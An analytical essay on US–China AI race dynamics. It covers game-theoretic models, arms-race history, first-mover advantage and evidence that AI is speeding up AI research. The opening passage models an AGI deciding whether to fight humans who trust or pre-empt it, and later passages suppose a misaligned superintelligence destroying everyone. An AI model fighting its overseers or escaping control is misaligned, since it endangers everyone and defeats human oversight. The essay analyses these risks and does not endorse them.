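The biggest difference between ordinary wars and a conflict with advanced AI is that the AI doesn't exist yet, so its developers have some influence over its aims, which Britain did not have over Germany's in 1914. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AGI or pre-empt it, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. Conflict is the only equilibrium if the AGI would gain by fighting humans who trusted it, but if it would lose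 by fighting them, its best response to trust is to cooperate. An AGI that expects humans to attack has more reason to fight, so treating a well-behaved AI as an enemy could help to make it hostile.

### How often arms races end in war

There has never been a war between humans and AIs, so Goldstein has to reason from theory. Arms races between states do have a historical record, which political scientists have debated for decades.

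Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in arms spending, so the score was high only if both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Diehl (1983) tried to replicate this with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and got a very different result. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about 77 per cent of the wars began without a prior mutual build-up.

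Wallace split wars with many participants into pairs of countries, so the world wars supplied most of his evidence, while Diehl counted each dispute as one case. Diehl also required both sides' spending to grow faster than a threshold, whereas Wallace's index could probably register a build-up by one side alone, according to Miller (2025), in *Simple Tests for Arms Races War*. With so few cases, small changes in definition could change the results a lot. Mike Horn, using another index in 1984, found that up to 9 of 15 six-year arms races ended in war, but only 6 of 13 twelve-year ones, according to a summary by James Morrow that *Literature Review* (2011) reproduces.

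Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arming on different sets of disputes and found a positive link between arms races and escalation to war every time. In one combination, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes (8 per cent). She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

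These studies could not test whether arms races keep the peace, because they all started from disputes and so left out any arms race that deterred both sides from having one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) instead identified arms races among "strategic rivals" from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. Miller follows the same method with newer data on confrontations between rivals. Of 95 confrontations that came after a mutual build-up, 20 became wars (21 per cent), compared with 180 of 2,229 others (8 per cent), though he warns that his measure of build-ups is still unfinished.

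These findings suggest that war is two or three times as likely after an arms race, though most confrontations after an arms race still don't end in war. It is harder to establish whether the arming causes the wars, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests that could distinguish a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for existing hostility and still found the link, but cases such as the Anglo-German naval race don't fit easily with a causal explanation. Germany had largely given up trying to match the Royal Navy by 1912, and the war two years later began in the Balkans.

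These percentages do not apply directly to AI. They describe military build-ups, so they are relevant at most to competition in autonomous weapons, and many of the cases predate nuclear weapons.

### What one case can support

A single case can prove that something is possible. The missile gap showed that capable, well-funded analysts can overestimate a rival's arsenal more than twentyfold, and the Manhattan Project showed that a government can keep building a weapon after the enemy that prompted it is no longer competing. Anyone who claims that such things couldn't happen with AI has to explain what has changed.

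We can't judge from one case how often something happens, and people tend to pick cases that turned out the way they expect. In 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of concentrated effort to cure cancer that had split the atom and taken man to the moon. Fifty-five years later, doctors treat many cancers much better but still have no general cure. A crash programme for AI safety might go like the Manhattan Project or like the war on cancer, depending largely on how much of the basic science researchers already understand. Physicists in 1942 understood most of what they needed to know about fission, but alignment researchers don't yet have a comparable understanding of their problem.

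Hatz finds that scholars often use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like nuclear weapons. They borrow its concepts, learn which policies would not transfer, and cite ambitious proposals from the 1940s so that ambitious proposals will be considered now. Prediction requires a much closer match. Someone who predicts that the AI race will end in war, as the summer of 1914 did, would have to know what caused that war, and historians still disagree about it.

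## Is going faster in each competitor's own interest?

Aschenbrenner thinks America and China would each be tempted to race whatever the other did. Many people find this obvious because AI developers are going fast and say that they have to. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this doesn't show that racing is in the developers' interest, because they could be racing even though it is bad for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines chess champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Playing chess there is a bad strategy for anyone who wants a prize.

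People cite the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else. They also cite it to justify not asking rivals to slow down, on the grounds that rivals have too much to gain from going fast. Grace points out that both justifications require racing to be in the competitors' interest, not just to be happening.

### Thin ice and wooden horses

Grace gave an earlier example in TIME in May 2023. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. One person realises that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob might go at any moment. Whoever gets ahead in an ordinary arms race can win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. Rushing can therefore be a mistake even for someone who cares about nobody else.

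In her 2026 example, cities are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, hurrying to get the prize before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Learning that a neighboring city is pulling in a horse is not, by itself, a good reason to pull in a bigger one.

But the cities in the analogy are separate, which makes caution look safer than it may be. Soldiers inside a rival's horse would sack the rival's city and might leave yours alone, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might not stop at a border. If it would destroy everyone wherever it was built, holding back seems to gain a country very little, because the country would die along with a reckless rival whose AI was misaligned and would lose to one whose AI was safe.

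The thin-ice analogy doesn't have this problem, since everyone is standing on the ice. Holding back could still help in two ways. Two people sprinting may be more likely to break the ice than one, and Bob may be getting ready to run only because he expects you to. Someone who thinks Bob will run regardless, and that a second runner adds no danger, has no selfish reason to stay put.

Whether going faster is in a competitor's own interest depends on facts that nobody can infer from how fast the competitors are going. Grace lists several in TIME, including how much going slower improves safety, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

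### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the last of these matters. Two countries each choose whether to develop superintelligence carefully or to race. Each country values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at *L*, and a disaster at 0. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. A country that races alone comes first 90 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first.

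Suppose *L* is 0, so losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. If both countries are careful, each has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.95 × 50, or 47.5. If one country races alone, it gets 0.7 × 90, or 63, and its careful rival gets 0.7 × 10, or 7. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 50, or 30. The table gives the same calculations for two higher values of *L*.

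| Value of a rival's safe win (*L*) | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 63 | 7 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 76 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 48 | Stag hunt |
| 80 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 54 | Care is best whatever the rival does |

When *L* is 0, racing is better against a careful rival (63 rather than 47.5) and against a racing one (30 rather than 7). Both countries therefore race and get 30, although both would have preferred 47.5. When *L* is 60, being careful is better against a careful rival, but racing is still slightly better against a racing one. When *L* is 80, being careful is better even against a racing rival. The best response to a careful rival changes when *L* is about 38, and the best response to a racing rival changes when it is about 70.

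The danger from AI is the same in every row. Two people who agree completely about the risk of disaster could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks a safe Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship and the other thinks it would be merely unpleasant.

The value of *L* also depends on whose interests we consider. Grace observes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most of us, though it matters a great deal to their researchers and investors. For a member of the public who doesn't care which company wins, *L* is 100. That person is better off with two careful companies (worth 95) than with two racing ones (worth 60), even if racing is each company's best move.

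Mutual caution isn't necessarily easy to achieve in a stag hunt, either. When *L* is 60, a country should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that its rival will be too. When *L* is 45, the game is still a stag hunt, but the country would need to be 75 per cent sure that its rival will be careful.

The numbers also illustrate the objection to the Trojan horse example. If a second racer added no danger, so that the risk stayed at 30 per cent when both countries raced, a country whose rival was racing would do better to race too for every value of *L* below 100.

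### How information can make a race more dangerous

Real developers can give up safety a little at a time, skipping one test and then another, rather than choosing only between care and racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety this way, and most later work starts from its model.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's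 success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The number *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with giving up safety. If *µ* is 0.1, the least skilled team can overtake the most skilled by giving up a tenth of its safety. If *µ* is 10, a team that abandons safety altogether will still usually lose to a much more skilled one.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In an equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

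Suppose first that there are two teams, that neither knows its own capability or the other's, and that *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. If a completely safe team lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which takes away 5 points. The team gains nothing, so both teams stay completely safe.

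With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it loses only 2 points from the same cut. A team that will probably lose has less reason to protect the value of winning. In general the teams settle on a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or on complete safety if that is 1 or more. For five teams this is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams have the most reason to cut corners. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and *µ* and *e* as before, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 33 per cent.

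If every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk of disaster rises again, to 42 per cent. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 in capability. If it were completely safe, the second team could overtake it by being a little less safe, so the leader would cut its own safety in response. This continues until the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.2. The second team could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

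More information is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, can see that cutting corners, for example by skipping a test, might change who wins. Without that information, a team has to plan for the average case, in which cutting corners probably wouldn't affect the result.

Less enmity always lowers the risk. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risks for two teams fall to 19 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk slightly when teams know only their own capabilities and skill counts for a lot, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

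In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams knew almost nothing about who was ahead, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each new model, so they know much more. Secrecy would not necessarily be safer overall, though. Information about capability increases the danger in this model, but partners in a stag hunt need information about each other's conduct. Ideally, a government would learn that its rival was keeping its promises without learning how close the rival was to winning, but inspectors who check for compliance may well find out how advanced the rival is.

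The model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it leaves out the possibility of stopping. It also assumes that any added safety reduces speed and that nobody can make a binding promise. Together, these assumptions produce the race to the bottom. The model also never counts a disaster as worse than losing to the most hated rival, and this matters a great deal.

### If somebody will build it anyway

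In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would choose to speed up at all. Their model assumes that one of the two will build AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either has sped up, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half.

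A country that speeds up against a steady rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.1, the gain from speeding up is 32, so each country's loss from the extra danger, *c*, would have to be more than 32 for mutual restraint to be stable.

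In their model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that is speeding up. This is because they assume, as they acknowledge, that the cost *c* is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Once the rival has sped up, a country already faces the full danger and might as well improve its chances of winning. That no longer follows if a second racer adds to the danger, as in the worked example.

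Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest, in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may or may not arrive. Each can threaten to speed up permanently if the other does. The threat can work if AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries do better in the meantime at the normal pace than they would if both sped up. But it weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish a country that speeds up. A government that hopes to rely on the threat should therefore want an agreement early. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

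Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, mainly because they let a disaster be much worse than losing. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if the state wins, and pausing carries none. They estimated the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The harm from a disaster is *C*, which can be any size.

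When states are evenly matched and a small lead in capability counts for a lot, their formulas make a joint pause stable if *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that a disaster is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of coming first, and would do so safely. Its pause therefore lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent, which is worthwhile if the disaster is bad enough. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, a state gains less by racing, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

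The model also partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead makes it possible to slow down. A state that would win 95 per cent of the time at equal speeds should pause whatever its rival does. But the rival, with little to lose, should then keep racing unless *C* is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

The paper presents its result as an argument for a moratorium on superintelligence, but the "pause" in its equations is really a slow race without any danger. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and its AI is perfectly safe. The result therefore depends on whether going slowly would solve the safety problem. If some risk remained after a pause, racing would look better than it does in the paper.

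### If nobody has to build it

Rivals have options besides building superintelligence quickly or slowly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace noted that people who feared a machine that would take over the world often tried to build a safer one first. Trying to stop anyone from building the machine seemed to her at least as obvious, and worth considering.

Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that a mutual agreement of this kind couldn't work. A country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them. But if building a misaligned superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

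A philosophy teacher replied with a simple model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If one side builds it, disaster follows with probability *q* and everyone loses *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W*. A country whose rival is holding back should hold back too if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, that is, if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

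A commenter on the post doubted that leaders would see it that way. The commenter argued that superintelligence might let an aging leader live almost indefinitely, so winning could be enormously valuable to that leader personally. The teacher thought this might affect the heads of AI companies but doubted that government leaders were thinking about it yet.

The teacher's formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, which decided everything in the worked example. It can do so because nobody loses if nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the worked example two careful countries still build it and one of them loses. But a ban also makes cheating more rewarding, because a rival that builds nothing can't come first. If a country broke the ban and built superintelligence carefully, with the same 5 per cent risk of disaster as in the worked example, that would be worth 95 to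 it, so it would obey the ban only if it valued its present situation at more than 95. If even careful development carried a 40 per cent risk, breaking the ban would be worth only 60, and a country that valued its present situation at 70 would obey it. A ban therefore suits governments that are fairly content with the present and doubt that anyone can build superintelligence safely.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make an argument of this kind in *The Manhattan Trap*, addressed to people who want America to race. They provisionally accept two assumptions these people make. The first is that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

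Katzke and Futerman argue that if those assumptions are right, a race is extremely dangerous for the countries in it. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would produce a lead that large, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or interfere. Control would then be especially hard to keep, because safety researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a handful of people overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which conflicts with the project's aim of defending democracy.

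They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. This is why they think an agreement could survive imperfect verification. But the threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than 2, and they chose those numbers to illustrate a stag hunt rather than estimating them.

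Another of their examples shows that concern for survival doesn't always lead to restraint. Suppose America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If America regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. To change America's mind, an agreement would have to reduce the risk of China building it to below 10 per cent.

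So the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends both on the racers' own assumptions and on the combined dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny being large enough to make racing alone worse than the status quo. They may well be that large, but someone who puts all those dangers at a few per cent can accept both of the racers' assumptions and still want to race.

### The dangers and what governments believe about them

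Rendall and colleagues also list three dangers of racing to superintelligence, but their first is that America might lose, since at most one country can win. The second is war, partly because a country could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The third is loss of control over AI, because a race would leave less time for alignment research, divert people and money from it, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together.

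The possibility of losing is a good reason not to start a race, but once a rival is racing, it is also a reason to go faster. The danger of losing control of AI doesn't give a country the same reason to speed up, because winning the race can itself cause it. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone, since a project that ignores safety may finish first.

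They also suggest that a government in any of these games could share what it learns about alignment with its rival, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research lowers the risk even if the rival keeps racing, but it would be less attractive if the research also made the rival's AI more capable.

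Governments decide whether to race based on the risk of disaster they believe in, which may differ from the actual risk they face. In the worked example with *L* at 60, both countries would be careful if each trusted the other. But if one government thinks the risk is 5 per cent whether or not anyone races, it values racing alone at 91.2 and mutual care at only 76, so it races. It also values a mutual race at 76, so it sees nothing to gain from an agreement. The other government still believes the original numbers, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race too, so one government's mistake puts both countries in a race with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

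This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise shared perceptions. Even if Washington and Beijing are both worried in private, each will expect the other to race, and will race too, unless it knows that the other is worried.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two industry leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, which would make restraint worthwhile if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Governments may be less worried, and Rendall and colleagues warn that those that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

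Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more concerned. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing attention, but much of it is from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

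A government that recognizes the danger may still decide to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In the worked example, such officials would be setting *L* close to 0. Better evidence about what their rival would do after winning could change their minds, even if better evidence about the dangers of AI might not.

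## Would the first to build superintelligence keep a decisive lead?

Officials who would rather risk losing control of AI than fall behind a rival must think they would stay behind. If China built superintelligence in March and an American company matched it in September, America would spend six anxious months behind. That would be a disaster only if China could use those months to make its lead permanent. The race framing therefore depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Without one, AI is an ordinary competition in which the leader changes from time to time.

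*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare a nuclear first strike with a race to build AGI. A state that launches a nuclear first strike gains *V* if it destroys all its rival's weapons, which has probability *π*, and suffers damage *D* if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, a strike is worthwhile only if *V* is more than *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*. With a one in ten chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than nine times the damage. In the paper's AGI race, fear of retaliation restrains nobody, because whoever comes second gets almost nothing and can't hit back. This result depends on the assumption that the winner's lead is decisive. If the loser still had a working nuclear arsenal, the winner would have to consider retaliation.

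Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to make it submit. They think a government considering any of these should say so openly. Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal with China after an American victory seems to require something similar, since Rendall and colleagues point out that America would have to intimidate the Chinese government or else disarm and overthrow it.

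### From a small lead to dominance

The usual account of how one company's lead of, say, six months turns into dominance begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Better models speed up the company's research, which produces better models still, and its lead grows. The account fails if each discovery becomes much harder than the last, if progress comes to depend on things AI can't speed up, or if rivals speed up just as much.

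The company also has to protect its lead, which it will lose if rivals work out its methods, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal the models themselves. Then somebody has to turn the models into weapons or wealth, and a rival may catch up while the factories are still being built. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the new weapons must be able to overcome that arsenal. The owner also has to stay in control of the AI throughout.

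A decisive lead therefore requires five things to go right. If each had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had gone right, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. People who expect a decisive lead would say that 70 per cent is too low for the later steps, because a superintelligence would be very good at building factories and designing weapons. The chance of a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the first step could take someone.

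### What followers can copy

Arbel and Tokson think rivals would copy the leader too quickly for its lead to last. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

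Developers can also learn from a rival's model without the rival's cooperation through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

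A leader may help its followers by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", which worked through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that giving a model more computation at this stage would produce new abilities, but they didn't know whether this would work on a large scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but its rivals now knew that the approach was worth investing in. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may cause its competitors to speed up too. They add that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate, and away from computing power, where America was ahead.

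But those four months run from the day OpenAI released o1, not from the day its researchers first got the method to work. A company that kept its best models for its own researchers would give rivals no outputs to train on and no demonstration to follow. It would still risk theft. Arbel and Tokson consider models in a private company's networked data centres easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities, and intruders have already taken proprietary data from at least one major AI company.

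They do acknowledge that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Both require enormous investment, industrial capacity and a great deal of unwritten know-how. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But a developer needs advanced chips to use those methods at full scale, so a lead in AI may last longer if it depends on hardware. A rival that stole a superintelligence would also need enough chips to run it.

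The economic gain from being first may also be smaller than the race framing implies. Many users treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them for price or convenience. A senior Google engineer wrote a memo entitled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", and the leading companies change places in the rankings almost every month. Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments. An office worker may hardly notice a difference between two models that would matter a great deal to someone looking for flaws in an enemy's software.

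### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that a lead could grow comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's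 earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

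Readers have to take some of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic also thinks AI knowledge leaks easily and is trying hard to prevent leaks.

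Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. Cotra reasons that if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

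Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistants don't supply that. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. The easiest discoveries also come first, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and staff have informally said about twelve. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had estimated that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling the square-root rule gives.

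These diminishing returns are part of Arbel and Tokson's case against a runaway lead. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits. But if each improvement in AI speeds up researchers by more than the growing difficulty slows them down, progress will keep accelerating. In that case, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's finding about bottlenecks covers only the next year, so the limits could still appear later, though perhaps too late to help a rival if an intelligence explosion came first.

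The evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work with humans still involved.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not contradict the October report. AI could do a lot of the work of designing, training and debugging new models without making the whole process much faster, for example if everyone still had to wait for the same experiments to finish. Kavukcuoglu also didn't give a measured rate of progress.

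None of this shows whether anyone's lead is growing. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but a lead also depends on how fast rivals are progressing.

### What happens to a six-month lead

A simple example shows how acceleration and copying interact. The unit of capability is one month of progress at the old pace, and the leader starts 6 units ahead. A developer that works twice as fast gains 2 units each month instead of 1. The rival may also copy a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The last column of the table shows how long the rival would need to reach the leader's position at that point, working at its own pace without copying.

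| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Share of gap copied each month | Gap after a year | Time for rival to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | None | 18 | 18 months |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 8.9 | 8.9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 4.1 | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 2 | None | 6 | 3 months |
| 2 | 1 for six months, then 2 | None | 12 | 6 months |

If a developer with a six-month lead doubles its speed while its rival's speed stays the same, the lead triples within a year, provided the rival copies nothing. If the rival copies a quarter of the gap each month, the lead shrinks instead. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the gap tends towards the size at which copying cancels out the leader's monthly gain. If the rival copies a sixth of the gap each month, the lead stays at six months.

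Copying at that rate would close about half of a fixed gap in four months. DeepSeek seems to have caught up faster than that after o1, though partly through its own research. A leader that hid its models and guarded them well might keep the rate of copying much lower.

If both developers double their pace at once, the gap stays the same size but the rival can cover it in half the time. The final row is closer to what recursive self-improvement might look like, where the rival speeds up only when its models reach the level the leader's models had at the start. The rival then stays six months behind unless it copies something or the leader slows down, and each of those months now contains twice as much progress. Arbel and Tokson, by contrast, expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

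### Turning models into power

If automated researchers could achieve ten years of ordinary progress in one, as Aschenbrenner expects, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that armies could use new ideas that quickly. A plan for a swarm of drones is no use until someone has built the factories and the armed forces have learned to fly the drones. That takes thousands of small decisions, about which people and organisations will disagree. So even if AI cut a ten-year weapons programme to two years, a country with a six-month lead could still be working on it when its rival had equally good models.

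In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint about a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that with a lead in AI, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that America must keep up with China, but thinks people who warn of a "lead" should say which capability they mean, how large the lead is and how long it would last. America could have the best model for mathematics while China had AI working in more of its factories.

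Some kinds of dominance would leave nuclear deterrence in place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting the nuclear balance, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals entirely at its mercy. Fearon accepts a modest version of subnuclear dominance, in which the first army to use AGI well might seize or hold disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground.

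### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A lead over America, China or Russia could be fully decisive only if it overcame their nuclear weapons. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence therefore matters more in the AGI race than AGI itself.

Deterrence depends on "second-strike capability", the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Fearon stresses that a country with this ability can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet America can't safely invade it. If that is right, any economic growth from AGI wouldn't help one nuclear power conquer another.

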